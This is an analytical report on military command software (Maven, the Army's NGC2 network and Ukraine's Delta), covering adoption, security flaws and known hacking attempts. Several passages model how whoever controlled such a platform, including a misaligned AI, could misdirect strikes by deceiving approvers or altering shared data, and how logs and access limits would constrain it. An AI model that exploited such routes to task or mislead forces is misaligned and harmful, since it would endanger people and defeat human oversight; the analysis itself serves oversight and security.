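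Other accounts also describe a tenfold increase. Central Command told GAO that it could identify and act on ten times as many targets a day after adopting tools from one of the CDAO's experiments. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) cites an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which ran part of Maven, who said that computer vision had raised the number of targets processed per day from under 100 to 1,000, and that Claude had raised it to 5,000. These may be separate measurements or one estimate repeated by different offices. The 5,000 figure is also somewhat doubtful, because the 18th Airborne Corps had given GAO the same number as one it hoped to reach, when its team was processing 55 targets a day.

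If the NGA official's numbers are right, staffs could process about 15 times as many targets as American forces struck on an average day in Iran. In that case, something else limited the campaign, perhaps aircraft, bombs or approvals. Another large gain in processing speed would add few strikes, but it would give more influence to the software that ranks the targets. When a force can strike only one candidate in 15, the ranking strongly affects which one it strikes, even if a person approves every strike.

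None of these figures measures accuracy. CSIS judges that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigor, but a count of targets cannot show that. Outsiders could check only if the Pentagon published how often strikes hit what the staff thought they were hitting, with and without the software. Steckler compares the Iran totals with the number of bombing sorties in the Vietnam War, which was also huge and was a poor measure of success. A formal investigation is examining an airstrike that killed more than 175 children and teachers at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Steckler does not say that Maven helped choose that target.

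### From five commands to whole services

In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year, $480 million contract to bring Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands, Albon reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (2024). A year later it raised the contract's ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. By March 2026 every combatant command was using the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

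| Date | Maven users | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Thousands (planned) | Albon |
| May 2025 | More than 20,000 | CSIS |
| January 2026 | About 50,000 | Harper |
| Mid-2026 | About 80,000 (estimate) | CSIS |
| September 2026 | More than 100,000 | Harper |

CSIS reached its estimate by starting from the 2025 figure and assuming, as Palantir claims, that the number of users doubles every six months. The claim holds up fairly well. At that rate, 20,000 users in May 2025 would have become about 50,000 by January 2026, the number that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, gave Harper's audience in September. Most of these people presumably have no authority to order a strike, and some use Maven for supply or budget data. But an intruder could steal the login to any of their accounts, so the attack surface has grown with the number of users.

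Maven also draws on more data than it used to. Central Command's version had 179 sources in 2024, according to journalist Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, cited by CSIS. The Pentagon's fiscal 2027 budget documents refer to thousands of data streams across the whole system, though a stream may be smaller than a source.

On March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record by the end of September, which would give it formal approval and its own line in the budget. He called AI-enabled decision-making "the cornerstone" of the CJADC2 strategy and asked for a plan that would consider placing Maven permanently under a CJADC2 office. GAO had complained eleven months earlier that CJADC2 lacked a framework, and Feinberg came close to offering a product, Maven, in place of one.

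The Pentagon planned to spend about $103 million on its joint command applications in fiscal 2025 and $240 million in fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027 it asked for more than $2 billion, including over $1.5 billion to widen access to Maven, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027*. The budget documents describe the aim as bringing command software "onto a single pane of glass" in place of "fragmented deployments". Part of the money would pay other companies to write applications that run on Maven. CSIS puts the combined request at $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, a Pacific project that GAO had listed as a separate effort.

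Feinberg's memo also changed Maven's authorizing official, who accepts the risk of running the system on military networks. The role moved from NGA to the undersecretary for research and engineering, whose directorate also oversees the office that runs Maven. The undersecretary must now deliver the system quickly and also decide whether it is safe enough to deliver. A former senior defense official, speaking anonymously, suspected that the rush had left "a lot of flaws" in the system's security, but no published test supports this. Northern Command and Transportation Command told DefenseScoop that they foresaw no trouble from the transition, but they had been asked about disruption to their work, not about security.

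Since October 1, 2026, Marine Corps units at every level have been under orders to give authorized personnel their own Maven accounts, Vincent (2026) reported in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*. Marines get accounts only on the networks they may already use. NATO also has its own version of the system, and on November 30 Adamowski (2026) reported in *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* that Poland had signed a contract for it. The $300 million contract covers every branch of the Polish armed forces, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch*.

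### A shared picture with ordering tools attached

Another former official, or possibly the same one, told DefenseScoop that platforms for commanding forces and for sharing a picture of the battlefield are "two fundamentally different things", and wanted to see which Maven would become. On the public evidence, it is still mainly a shared picture, with added tools for issuing orders.

No ordinary Maven account gives its user anything close to command of the American military. Maven's limits on each role should keep a logistics planner in Illinois from sending a bomber over Iran. The system runs on separate networks for unclassified, secret and top secret work, and the commands' versions also remain partly separate. The Pentagon describes those versions as fragmented in its budget documents, and sources told DefenseScoop for *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* that the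 department had disclosed little about its progress beyond that stage. An intruder who stole one commander's login would gain that commander's powers over the forces under that command, which could be terrible but would fall far short of a takeover.

Whoever controlled Maven's own code could change what users see, which targets rank highest and what commanders believe they are approving, perhaps at several commands at once. If the artillery's computer verifies that an authorized person approved the order, whoever controlled Maven would still have to deceive that person. If it accepts any correctly formatted order from Maven, they could task the guns directly, and only the crew could stop the guns from firing. CSIS, Probasco and Stanley don't describe the connection in enough detail to tell which is the case.

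So the platform's taskable share, counting only what it could order without deceiving anyone, is probably small today. The share it could misdirect by deceiving people is much larger, and has grown each time a headquarters gave up its older systems. Merging the commands' separate versions under one set of administrators would increase both shares, and the Pentagon has asked Congress for money to end the fragmentation. Weapons that carried out Maven's orders without a crew would increase the taskable share far more, but they are some way off.

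In his paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, treats Maven in Iran as a case of centralized decision-making at a combatant command. He argues that taking AI from there to the units and their weapons is much harder, and names eight barriers: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, testing, integration into units, and human oversight.

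Steckler's examples mostly involve drones. The Army tried for years to pair its Shadow drone with Apache helicopters. Infantry units had valued the Shadow for reconnaissance, but it took too long to launch and couldn't fly in winds that the Apaches could handle, so helicopter crews saw it as a burden. In 2024, while the Navy was fighting the Houthis off Yemen, the captain of a warship put off installing an AI-based software update because of doubts about using it in combat. Even in Ukraine, where drones are everywhere, Steckler found that each one still needed at least one human pilot. The technical barriers may be the first to be overcome. He expects large aircraft, which have room for bigger sensors and computers, will soon be able to fly and fight with much less human control.

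These barriers limit how many weapons an AI could direct without people. They do much less to stop people from carrying out a bad order that reaches them through a trusted system, and the crews in Iran struck 13,000 targets while all eight barriers were in place. Steckler also expects a war with an opponent such as China to weaken most of the barriers, because the services would shorten reviews and accept tools they resist in peacetime. Any protection the barriers give would then be weakest when Maven had the most forces to direct.

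He doesn't want to remove all of them. He would keep, but modernize, thorough testing and real human authority over the use of force. The Pentagon has moved the other way on testing. In May 2025 it ordered its testing office's staff cut by nearly 74 percent and the office's budget by 80 percent, though in the following year's budget request it promised that Maven would get "rigorous testing and evaluation standards". Human authority is even easier to weaken. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and leaves commanders a lot of room to decide what is appropriate. Pilots told Steckler that they waited about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. Different rules of engagement explain much of that difference, and a defense secretary can change those rules without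 new technology.

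## The US Army's new command network and its 2025 security memo

Steckler expected the hardest step to be getting AI out of headquarters and into units. The US Army is building a network that would make this possible, called Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), to link a division's headquarters, vehicles, drones, guns and soldiers' tablets. In September 2025, seven weeks after the Army announced the contract for a prototype, one of its security officials rated the system "very high risk", largely because it had few internal limits on what a user could access.

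### What the network joins

An Army division usually has more than 10,000 soldiers and has run its artillery, intelligence and supply on different software. NGC2 should let all of them use the same information. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes its four layers. The transport layer consists of radios and satellite links, and the infrastructure layer consists of servers and cloud computing. The data layer runs on those servers and feeds the application layer, which soldiers see on their screens. If a scout reports a tank, the report travels by radio to a server and enters the data layer. The artillery's and the supply planner's applications can then both show it.

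On July 18, 2025, the Army awarded $99.6 million to a team led by Anduril, an American maker of drones and military software, to build a prototype in 11 months for the 4th Infantry Division in Colorado, according to the U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (2025). The team included Palantir, Microsoft and smaller companies such as Striveworks, which handled AI integration. Anduril's Lattice software connected the parts. The Army also hired a team led by Lockheed Martin to build a different data layer for the 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii, according to the U.S. Army's *Army announces additional competitive award for Next Generation Command and Control*.

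Anduril said it had the prototype working in a field test eight weeks after the award. It also said that soldiers at Fort Carson had fired 26 live howitzer missions "in seconds" with the new software, while older equipment kept delaying the crews beside them. This is the company's account of its own product, but it is easy to believe because the system removes retyping.

### What Chiulli found

Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer, signed the memo on September 5. He was the prototype's authorizing official, the role that Feinberg moved for Maven. The trade outlet Breaking Defense broke the story on October 1 in Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. Two days later, Stone (2025) gave more detail for Reuters in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very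 high risk'*.

Any authorized user could open every application and all the data, whatever the user's clearance or job. "We cannot control who sees what," Chiulli wrote. A flaw like this in a separate supply system would let a clerk read all the supply records, but on the prototype the clerk could also read classified information unrelated to supply. An intruder could have done the same with any user's stolen password, without having to work out which officers had access to the valuable data.

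This finding is mainly about seeing data. The access also covered applications, but it is unclear from the published accounts whether an ordinary user could change records or send a fire mission. That question matters because on September 16, eleven days after the memo, one of the division's batteries was firing howitzers in the prototype's first exercise. Neither the Army nor Anduril has said when the access limits took effect. The guns still had crews, who could presumably have refused to fire at a target outside the range.

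The prototype also kept no log of what users did. When a force keeps supply, intelligence and artillery data in separate systems, someone collecting all three has to log in to three systems or phone three offices, and staff at any of them might become suspicious. On a shared platform, the same person can collect everything in one place, so a log may be the only trace. Without one, investigators who discovered a break-in could not tell what the intruder had read. A log would also let investigators review what a misaligned AI had done once they suspected it, even if it had raised no alarm at the time.

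Chiulli's other main complaint was that the platform hosted applications from outside companies that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three more each had over 200 unassessed flaws, though code scanners raise many false alarms, so not all of these would give an attacker a way in. A bad application on a laptop used only to plan convoys puts those convoys at risk, but on a shared platform it threatens whatever else it can reach. If the prototype's applications were as unrestricted as its users, they could reach everything on the platform.

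The flaws were worse in combination because an intruder could have entered through an unassessed application, read whatever was there and left no record. That is presumably why Chiulli warned that an enemy might gain "persistent undetectable access". Chiulli blamed management as well as code, complaining of "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight.

None of the reported findings is specifically about AI. But the Army wants the data layer to supply AI tools with data, and an AI agent running under an ordinary account would have had the same free access as the clerk, without anyone having to decide to grant it.

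### The replies

Anduril told Stone that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that it had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Its founder, Palmer Luckey, said in Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* that the company had turned on features that Lattice already had but the initial prototype did not include. He accused the people behind the leak of knowing this.

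Luckey's explanation is plausible for the access limits and the logging, which are settings in a lot of commercial software, and it would account for a quick repair. It can't account for the outside applications, because Anduril can't remove a flaw from another company's code by changing settings in Lattice. Luckey also largely concedes Chiulli's point, since his explanation means that the controls existed but soldiers were using the network before anyone turned them on.

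A Palantir spokesperson said, "No vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform." This may well be true, but Chiulli was judging the assembled system and the applications it hosted, and a secure platform gives little protection if the system around it lets every user in.

Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, presented the episode as an example of the security process working. In a statement quoted in *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025), he said the Army had quickly identified the vulnerabilities and helped the vendor mitigate them. On October 3, four weeks after the memo, he told Stone that the developers had fixed many of the issues within weeks or days, and that he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities. Fixes that quick would be very fast compared with those in the weapons programs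 that GAO audited in 2018.

Garciga added that the Army might soon grant Palantir's cloud service, which NGC2 relies on, a "continuous authority to operate" so software updates could go out faster. Such an authority generally replaces a full review of each release with constant monitoring. It would speed up security fixes, but it depends on the kind of record-keeping the prototype had lacked.

Mike Obadal, the Army's under secretary, objected to how Chiulli had raised the problems. "Writing a memo is not how we're going to do business," he said, and he wanted officials to discuss such concerns instead. A discussion may well get a flaw fixed sooner, but it leaves no list for later testers to check the fixes against. Without this memo, the public would probably not have heard of the flaws.

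### Whether anyone has confirmed the fixes

Nobody independent of the Army and its contractors has publicly confirmed the fixes. Officials have given a fair amount of testimony, most of it in July 2026, when about 10,000 soldiers tried NGC2 in a mock war at Fort Irwin, in the Mojave Desert.

The testimony addresses two of Chiulli's complaints fairly directly. Joe Welch, who oversees the Army's command-and-control modernization, said in Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) that every application now goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before soldiers use it. An officer of the 4th Infantry Division said that monitoring tools had detected one application behaving oddly during recent testing and had automatically quarantined it while investigators looked into it. This would have been impossible on a platform that recorded nothing, so some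 monitoring evidently works. Army Cyber Command also said it had assessed the system's defenses over the past year, but gave no results.

There is less information about who can see what. Soon after the leak, Army leaders called data security and identity management a foundation for NGC2, according to GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*, but that is a statement of priorities. Meanwhile, soldiers wanted easier logins, because an early version of the tablet software made them repeatedly type long passwords in combat gloves inside moving vehicles. Commanders had the vendors change it so that soldiers log in once, with further checks in the background. Soldiers under fire need this, but it also means that a tablet captured while its owner is logged in may be useful to the enemy until a background check locks it.

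The formal evaluations don't establish whether the network is secure. In May 2026 the division practiced under simulated cyber and electronic attack, but the Army published no score. Army evaluators did report on an earlier exercise, held in January and February. According to GAO, they found progress in all four layers and listed a review of system vulnerabilities among the subjects for future events. So several months after Garciga's interview, the Army's test command still had at least part of that review to do. GAO's audit, published in August, examined the schedule and the cost and did not mention the memo. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Congress had considered withholding half of the program's money until it had proof that the system worked, but such proof would not necessarily show that the network was hard to break into.

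The developers probably fixed most of the problems Chiulli listed. The officials' accounts are specific, and a quarantined application is the kind of event we would expect if they were true. How well the system would withstand a skilled intruder is unknown. The Army has good reason to keep the system's flaws secret, but it could publish an overall verdict on the system's security without describing them, much as the Pentagon's testing office reports how many systems it found survivable.

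### One data layer for the whole Army

For about a year, the Army had two data layers. Lockheed updated an older network to make its version, while Anduril built its own from scratch, according to Breaking Defense's *Army picks Anduril to lead Next Gen C2 common data layer baseline* (2026). An intruder who found a flaw in one would probably have needed a different flaw to break into the other.

On June 22, 2026, the Army chose Anduril to lead a common data layer. It consists of Lattice, Palantir's Foundry software and a data platform from a smaller company, Raft, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). Lockheed kept its role at the 25th Infantry Division but now helps install Anduril's layer there, and Anduril hoped to finish that installation by the end of the year, according to DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data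 layer baseline*. In the fall, the Army gave Anduril another contract, worth up to $1.8 billion over five years, to extend the layer to more units, Lawrence (2026) reported in *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*.

The first units are at different stages, as Lawrence (2026), in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*, and GAO describe:

| Formation | What it has or is receiving |
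|---|---|
| 4th Infantry Division | All four layers |
| 25th Infantry Division | Anduril's data layer in place of Lockheed's, on older communications hardware |
| III Armored Corps | Transport and infrastructure only, so far |
| I Corps (Pacific) | All four layers, starting with software in October 2026 |

The Army's tentative goal is to equip 11 divisions and four corps with the network by the end of fiscal 2032. In a force of that size, a single layer lets divisions share targets without translating the data, lets a company write an application once, and lets developers fix a flaw once for everybody.

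An unknown flaw in the layer could also expose every unit that runs it. If only the 4th Infantry Division ran the layer, such a flaw would expose one division in 11. A stolen password would let a thief into only one division's copy, provided that each division runs its own copy with its own administrators. The Army doesn't explain in its announcements how separate it will keep the copies, and that decision may affect the exposure more than its choice of supplier did. Palantir also supplies Maven, so a flaw in any code the two systems share could expose the combatant commands as well.

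Anduril has said that "No single company should control every element" of the Army's command system, and in one sense the Army has followed that advice. The platform at Fort Irwin ran more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, and the Army has since hired nine companies to write more for $93.6 million (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*). But more depends on the data layer than on any single application. If one application fails or gives false information, soldiers can compare it with the others, whereas a false entry in the data layer could appear in all of them. The data layer accounted for only $140 million, about 4 percent, of the $3.3 billion that the Army requested for NGC2 in fiscal 2026, so its share of the budget is a poor measure of the danger.

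For now, the network mainly connects forces and does much less to direct them. Soldiers at Fort Irwin were also struggling with new drones that weren't yet linked to NGC2. Some kept maps on whiteboards because they were still learning to use their tablets, and a network intruder couldn't edit those maps. Soldiers told DefenseScoop in *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) that hardware overheated and connections dropped fairly often, though they liked seeing one another's locations in real time.

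Army Secretary Dan Driscoll wants the system in every division within two or three years, and told senators in May that the biggest risk to the Army's modernization was "not going fast enough". The Army had good reasons for the rush that Chiulli complained of. The network that NGC2 replaces began reaching units in 2004, and in Ukraine a faint radio signal can draw a drone strike on a command post within minutes. Smaller headquarters that move often should save lives.

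Chiulli was describing a prototype a few weeks old, so the memo is poor evidence about the software I Corps is receiving now. It is more useful as evidence that the developers connected the applications and let users in before they limited and recorded what those users could do. Developers of other programs will be tempted to do the same, because a demonstration visibly fails when data doesn't get through but looks fine when users can see too much. In Colorado, the delay in adding these controls seems to have lasted weeks and affected one division. Each new application could repeat the problem in more units at once, unless the Army completes the checks Welch described before the application goes live.

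## Ukraine's Delta system

According to *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026), Driscoll told the Senate in May that Ukraine already had what the US Army lacked, a single network that joins "every single drone, every sensor and every shooting platform." That network, Delta, is battle management software built around a live digital map, which Ukrainian troops open on laptops, tablets and phones. Driscoll overstated how much of the force Delta joins, but Ukraine has fought a large war with it, and Russian hackers have been trying to get into it since at least 2022. Delta therefore provides evidence about actual attacks, not just the possible ones Chiulli warned of.

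### From a volunteers' map to a ministerial order

In 2014 a volunteer group called Aerorozvidka was testing reconnaissance drones against Russian-backed separatists in eastern Ukraine. The volunteers relayed drone sightings to the artillery through a chain of radio calls, and the target had often left before a gun could fire. In 2016 they began building a shared digital map to mark targets on instead. Yaroslav Honchar, a co-founder, told Méheut and Konovalova that NATO financed the work and that for years the Ukrainian army largely resisted using the map, keeping to paper maps and radios.

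The Russian invasion of February 2022 gave the army a reason to switch. From a headquarters in nearly encircled Kyiv, Honchar used Delta to combine reports, including tips from civilians who had watched tanks pass their houses, into a live picture of the Russian advance. Ukrainian troops then struck the advance at its weaker points. According to a late 2024 CSIS study, the developers released more than 30 updates that year. The study, *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, attributes Delta's success to developers who made one useful tool and then added others as soldiers needed them, much as Maven grew, whereas the Pentagon was planning CJADC2 from the top down.

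Ukraine officially adopted Delta in February 2023, according to *Joker DPR and the Information War* (2023) by the American security company Recorded Future. That year the defense ministry's innovation center took the system over from the volunteers. The center, which the ministry launched in 2021, works much like a medium-sized software company, according to Scroll.media's *DELTA Officially Adopted by All Defense Forces*. By August 2024 the official adoption covered the National Guard, the border guards and the police as well as the armed forces.

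In August 2025 Defense Minister Denys Shmyhal ordered Ukraine's forces to use Delta at every level as their "unified source for data exchange", according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system has been deployed across all levels*. Two months later the number of units using it had risen by nearly 10 percent, the ministry reported in *Order on implementing DELTA provides Defence Forces with a legal framework*. Such a small rise after an order to the whole army suggests that most of the units that wanted Delta already had it.

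### From a sighting to a strike

Méheut and Konovalova watched Delta at work in an underground command post on the eastern front. Live drone video filled the screens, with colored frames around whatever the software had detected: green for Russian equipment, blue for Ukrainian forces, and orange where the two were hard to tell apart. A frame flashed red around a Russian soldier running along a tree line. A duty officer entered the soldier's coordinates, and a marker appeared on every nearby unit's map. Within minutes three attack drones were in the air. The first missed, so the officer sent the location and a video of the attempt to drone teams from two other units.

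The map, Delta Monitor, is still the core of the system. Each object on it comes with a classification, an image and the source of the report, so a user who doubts a marker can contact the person who placed it. An officer can click on a Russian howitzer and see when someone first spotted it, how often Ukrainian units have attacked it and which ones. The map replaces most of the old radio calls.

Vezha handles Delta's video. A territorial defense battalion wrote it for its own use, and the ministry's center improved it and integrated it into Delta in 2024. Avengers, the center's AI platform, searches the video for Russian equipment. In September 2024 the ministry said that Avengers was finding about 12,000 pieces a week. A year later it put the accuracy at about 70 percent and the average detection time at 2.2 seconds. It did not separate missed equipment from false detections, although overlooking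 a tank and mistaking a tractor for one have very different consequences.

Delta now carries more than 75,000 video streams a day. If the average stream lasted 20 minutes (a guess), watching them all would take more than 3,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Ukraine can hardly monitor this much video without AI, and people will tend to look where the AI has drawn a box.

### Mission Control becomes the single record

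In 2024 Mission Control, Delta's tool for managing drone flights, was essentially a timetable laid out like a spreadsheet. Crews entered the time, place and type of each mission so that they would not jam one another or compete for the same radio frequencies. CSIS reported that crews planned about 106,000 missions a month with it, or roughly 3,500 a day. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The Mission Control module is now accessible to all DELTA users* gives only 900 a day. The ministry may have counted completed missions rather than planned ones, or counted at a different time.

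At the end of January 2026 a new defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, ordered every drone crew to enter its drone type, launch point, route and mission in Mission Control, a part of Delta, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Mykhailo Fedorov signs order to launch Mission Control*. By March 26 every corps was using it, as Levytska (2026) reported in *Ukraine has deployed unified drone management system in two months*. The ministry also abolished forms 5.31 and 5.32, the spreadsheets in which units had reported their drone flights. A busy unit could spend several hours filling them in, and they then had to be passed up the chain of command. Commanders from the battalion to the General Staff can now see the same data within minutes, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Two months since the launch of Mission Control within the DELTA ecosystem*.

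A tool for keeping drones out of each other's way became the official record of what the drone force does. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 150,000 digital reports*, the ministry also wants to base purchases on it. In 2024, an intruder who altered the timetable could have caused some collisions and jammed flights. Altering the record today might also mislead the General Staff about which units are succeeding and which drones work.

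The old forms were a second record, and the officers at several levels who handled them might have noticed an absurd entry. The forms were probably a poor safeguard, because tired crews make mistakes in spreadsheets and can pad them. A complete digital record also helps investigators, who would have had no log to consult on the US Army's prototype. But if the digital record is false, there is now less to compare it with.

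Delta is expanding to other weapons. Units began using it to plan and report ground-robot missions around the turn of the year, and 82 units joined in two weeks of December, according to ArmyInform's *DELTA expands* (2026). Fedorov said artillery would be next.

### What the ministry's figures measure

In August 2025 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence said that Delta supported strikes on more than 2,000 targets a day. In June 2026 troops recorded 200,218 drone strikes, or more than 6,600 a day, according to the ministry's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*. These are the ministry's own figures, and they don't prove that Delta caused the strikes. Crews might have found the same targets by radio, and the higher count might reflect more drone flights.

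The two figures also may not cover the same things. The 2026 figure includes downed enemy drones and hits on shelters. The ministry also reports 820,000 engagement results over the past year, which is hard to reconcile with its monthly totals. Those rose steadily from 105,798 in January to 200,218 in June, so the first half of 2026 must have produced at least 729,000. That would leave at most 91,000 for the second half of 2025, or about 500 a day, but the ministry was then reporting more than 2,000 a day. The 820,000 figure must therefore cover a narrower set of results.

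Under a program called ePoints, units earn points for confirmed hits, and the ministry rewards the most successful units. The program probably makes the record more complete, because crews get no points for hits they don't document. It may also draw crews toward targets that are easy to film, and an AI planner trained on the record could learn to favor those targets too.

The time taken by particular tasks is better evidence of Delta's value. A battalion chief of staff in the Khartiia Corps told Méheut and Konovalova that at least 20 minutes used to pass between a unit's report of an enemy position and the first artillery rounds, and that it now takes three to five. In a 2025 exercise in Estonia, Ukrainian drone units using Delta decimated NATO formations in simulations. The Ukrainians also had more than three years' experience of fighting with drones, so the result can't be attributed to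 the software alone, but the faster artillery response is what one would expect from replacing radio calls with a shared map.

### Servers abroad and phones at the front

Delta stores and processes its data on servers in foreign countries, so Russia cannot destroy it by bombing a building in Kyiv. But Ukraine has to trust the servers' operators and host governments. Troops connect to the servers over the internet using a web browser or phone app, often through Starlink satellites at the front. Attackers can therefore also try to log in from far away.

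Lieutenant Colonel Yelyzaveta Boiko, who works on Delta, called it "Google for military" because one login opens its various modules, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Battlefield Innovation* (2024). Someone who stole a login could open them too, but only as far as that account's permissions allow. Permissions differ by level of command, and whoever owns a video stream decides who may watch it. A private's stolen login should therefore reveal much less than a general's, whereas on the American prototype it would not have mattered whose login was stolen. Even a private's login might show where that soldier's unit is dug in. As of late 2024 Delta also never deleted data, so a stolen account might reveal old positions and habits.

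The phones and tablets are harder to control because many belong to the soldiers or came from donors. Delta's developers built a device management system that creates a separate, encrypted area on the phone. Soldiers can install 68 approved applications there, and administrators can erase the data remotely if the phone is lost. Using the system was voluntary in 2024, so the soldiers who cared least about security could skip it. Remote erasure also presumably requires someone to report the loss and the phone to go online again, and neither is certain after a Russian unit has overrun a trench.

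### What attackers have reached

Most of the publicly known attacks on Delta have targeted its users and their devices. In August 2022 attackers set up a copy of Delta's login page and obtained one user's data, a developer said in The Record's *Military operations software in Ukraine was hit by Russian hackers*. On November 1 the pro-Russian hacking group Joker DPR claimed to have broken into Delta and to be watching the army use it in real time, but the ministry denied any breach.

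Both statements probably went too far. Recorded Future examined the images and documents that the group published and found that most of them could have come from individual user accounts, through an insider or stolen passwords. The Record also reported that the hackers had obtained limited access. Recorded Future further argued that Ukraine would not have formally adopted Delta three months later if the breach had been serious, but a country at war might well adopt a flawed system because it had nothing better. The published material is stronger evidence, and it suggests that the access limits worked and that the hackers saw roughly what the account owners could see.

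In December 2022 CERT-UA, the government's computer emergency team, reported another attempt. Delta's users had received messages from a ministry employee's hacked email account, telling them to update their security certificates. The supposed update installed software that steals documents, emails and browsing data. According to *UAC-0142 APT targets Ukraine’s Delta military intelligence program* (Paganini, 2022), Delta's developers alerted CERT-UA on December 17, and CERT-UA warned the public the next day. A ministry spokesperson said her department responds immediately when users are compromised and had stopped this attack in the preparation stage. Her statement leaves unclear whether some users' computers were infected, but The Record, which had first reported a breach, corrected its story to say that hackers had only targeted Delta.

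Before the August 2023 attempt, Russian forces had captured Ukrainian army tablets on the battlefield. Hackers planned to use the tablets' existing access to spread malicious software, according to the SBU, Ukraine's security service. The SBU found nearly ten malicious programs, all designed to extract information, and said it had blocked the attempt together with the armed forces. It blamed Sandworm, a hacking group run by Russian military intelligence. The SBU called the target the army's "combat data exchange system" and did not name Delta, so the hackers may have been after another system.

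British officials were less reassuring. They judged it highly likely that the software had been used to try to steal military information, according to Ukrinform's *Russia trying to steal information from Ukrainian military through malware*. That judgment leaves open whether some data got out before the SBU acted. Britain and its allies also rated the programs as "low to medium sophistication" and found little effort to hide them, VOA (2023) reported, which may partly explain why Ukraine caught them. A more careful intruder might still be inside, and would not appear in any public list of attacks.

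The latest claim is from November 18, 2026, when a pro-Russian hacker called PalachPro told Russian state media that he had obtained soldiers' personal data and unit positions from Delta, according to *Пророссийский хакер получил доступ к информации о подразделениях ВСУ* (Пескова, 2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Izvestia. Joker DPR's exaggeration is a reason to doubt the claim, and so is the publicity, since a spy with good access to an enemy's map would normally keep quiet about it.

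In each of these cases the attackers wanted to see data, and none is known to have changed what Ukrainian troops saw. In June 2026, hackers replaced map data in a Russian battle system with Ukrainian flags and disruptive messages, according to *Military software linked to Russian battlefield operations hacked* (Udinmwen, 2026). Operators would notice the flags at once, but an intruder who moved a few markers by half a kilometer might go unnoticed for longer and could do more harm.

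Besides limiting access, Ukraine requires developers who can see users' personal data to take regular polygraph tests. The system also checks for suspicious patterns of behavior, and foreign partners test it for vulnerabilities. The ministry also says that an independent assessment found that Delta still met cybersecurity standards after Vezha and Avengers were added. Polygraphs are unreliable, and a system that meets a standard can still fail under attack. The partners' tests are therefore probably the most useful of these defenses, but neither they nor the polygraphs would do much to reveal a misaligned AI.

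### Kropyva as a second map

Ukrainian forces have always used other maps alongside Delta. Kropyva, a battle management program that first became popular with artillery units, was among the army's three most-used combat systems in 2024. It exchanged data with Delta, but the two were not fully integrated. Rozouvan reported in *Ukraine's Delta system to become ‘only source for data transfers' across AFU* that in August 2025 Kropyva was still popular, and it was unclear when Delta would be fully integrated across the forces or whether it would become their main command system.

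This overlap gives Ukraine some protection. Recorded Future assumed that if intruders had seriously penetrated Delta in 2022, the army would have moved to another system such as Kropyva. An officer who distrusts a marker on one map can check the other, but this doesn't provide independent confirmation if Kropyva got the marker from Delta. The two programs may also run on the same phone, so anyone who captures it could gain access to both.

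Shmyhal's order and the plan to add artillery to Mission Control both point toward a single system. That would spare gunners the burden of updating two maps under fire. If the army wants Kropyva as a fallback, some units will have to keep using it, because crews who have not opened it for a year will be slow with it when Delta fails.

### Which powers Delta concentrates

Delta's main parts give their users different powers:

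| Part | What it does | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| Delta Monitor | Shows objects on a shared map and lets troops add more | Seeing, changing |
| Vezha | Streams drone video for analysis | Seeing |
| Avengers | Detects and labels equipment in the video | Changing, and in effect recommending |
| Mission Control | Plans, coordinates and records drone missions | Seeing, changing, some tasking |
| Target Hub | Manages the engagement of targets | Probably recommending and some tasking |

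Delta mostly concentrates the power to see the battlefield and, almost as much, the power to change what others see. Troops add more than 8 million objects to its map every month, so many people must be able to alter it. Delta's role in making recommendations is growing with its AI. People also use the software to assign some tasks.

The evidence that Delta can be used to assign tasks comes mainly from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's descriptions of its tools. When the ministry opened Mission Control to all users, it said the tool covered "real-time task coordination" and the allocation of zones of responsibility. Soldiers also learn "target engagement management" in Target Hub, according to *DELTA*, the ministry's announcement of a training course. At a 2024 exercise in Portugal, the Ukrainian navy used Delta to coordinate more than 50 uncrewed vehicles. In the bunker, however, the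 duty officer gave two other units what they needed for an attack, and their crews still had to launch and fly the drones. Mission Control's data also come largely from the crews, who enter their own routes. Neither CSIS nor the ministry describes Delta sending an attack drone without a crew.

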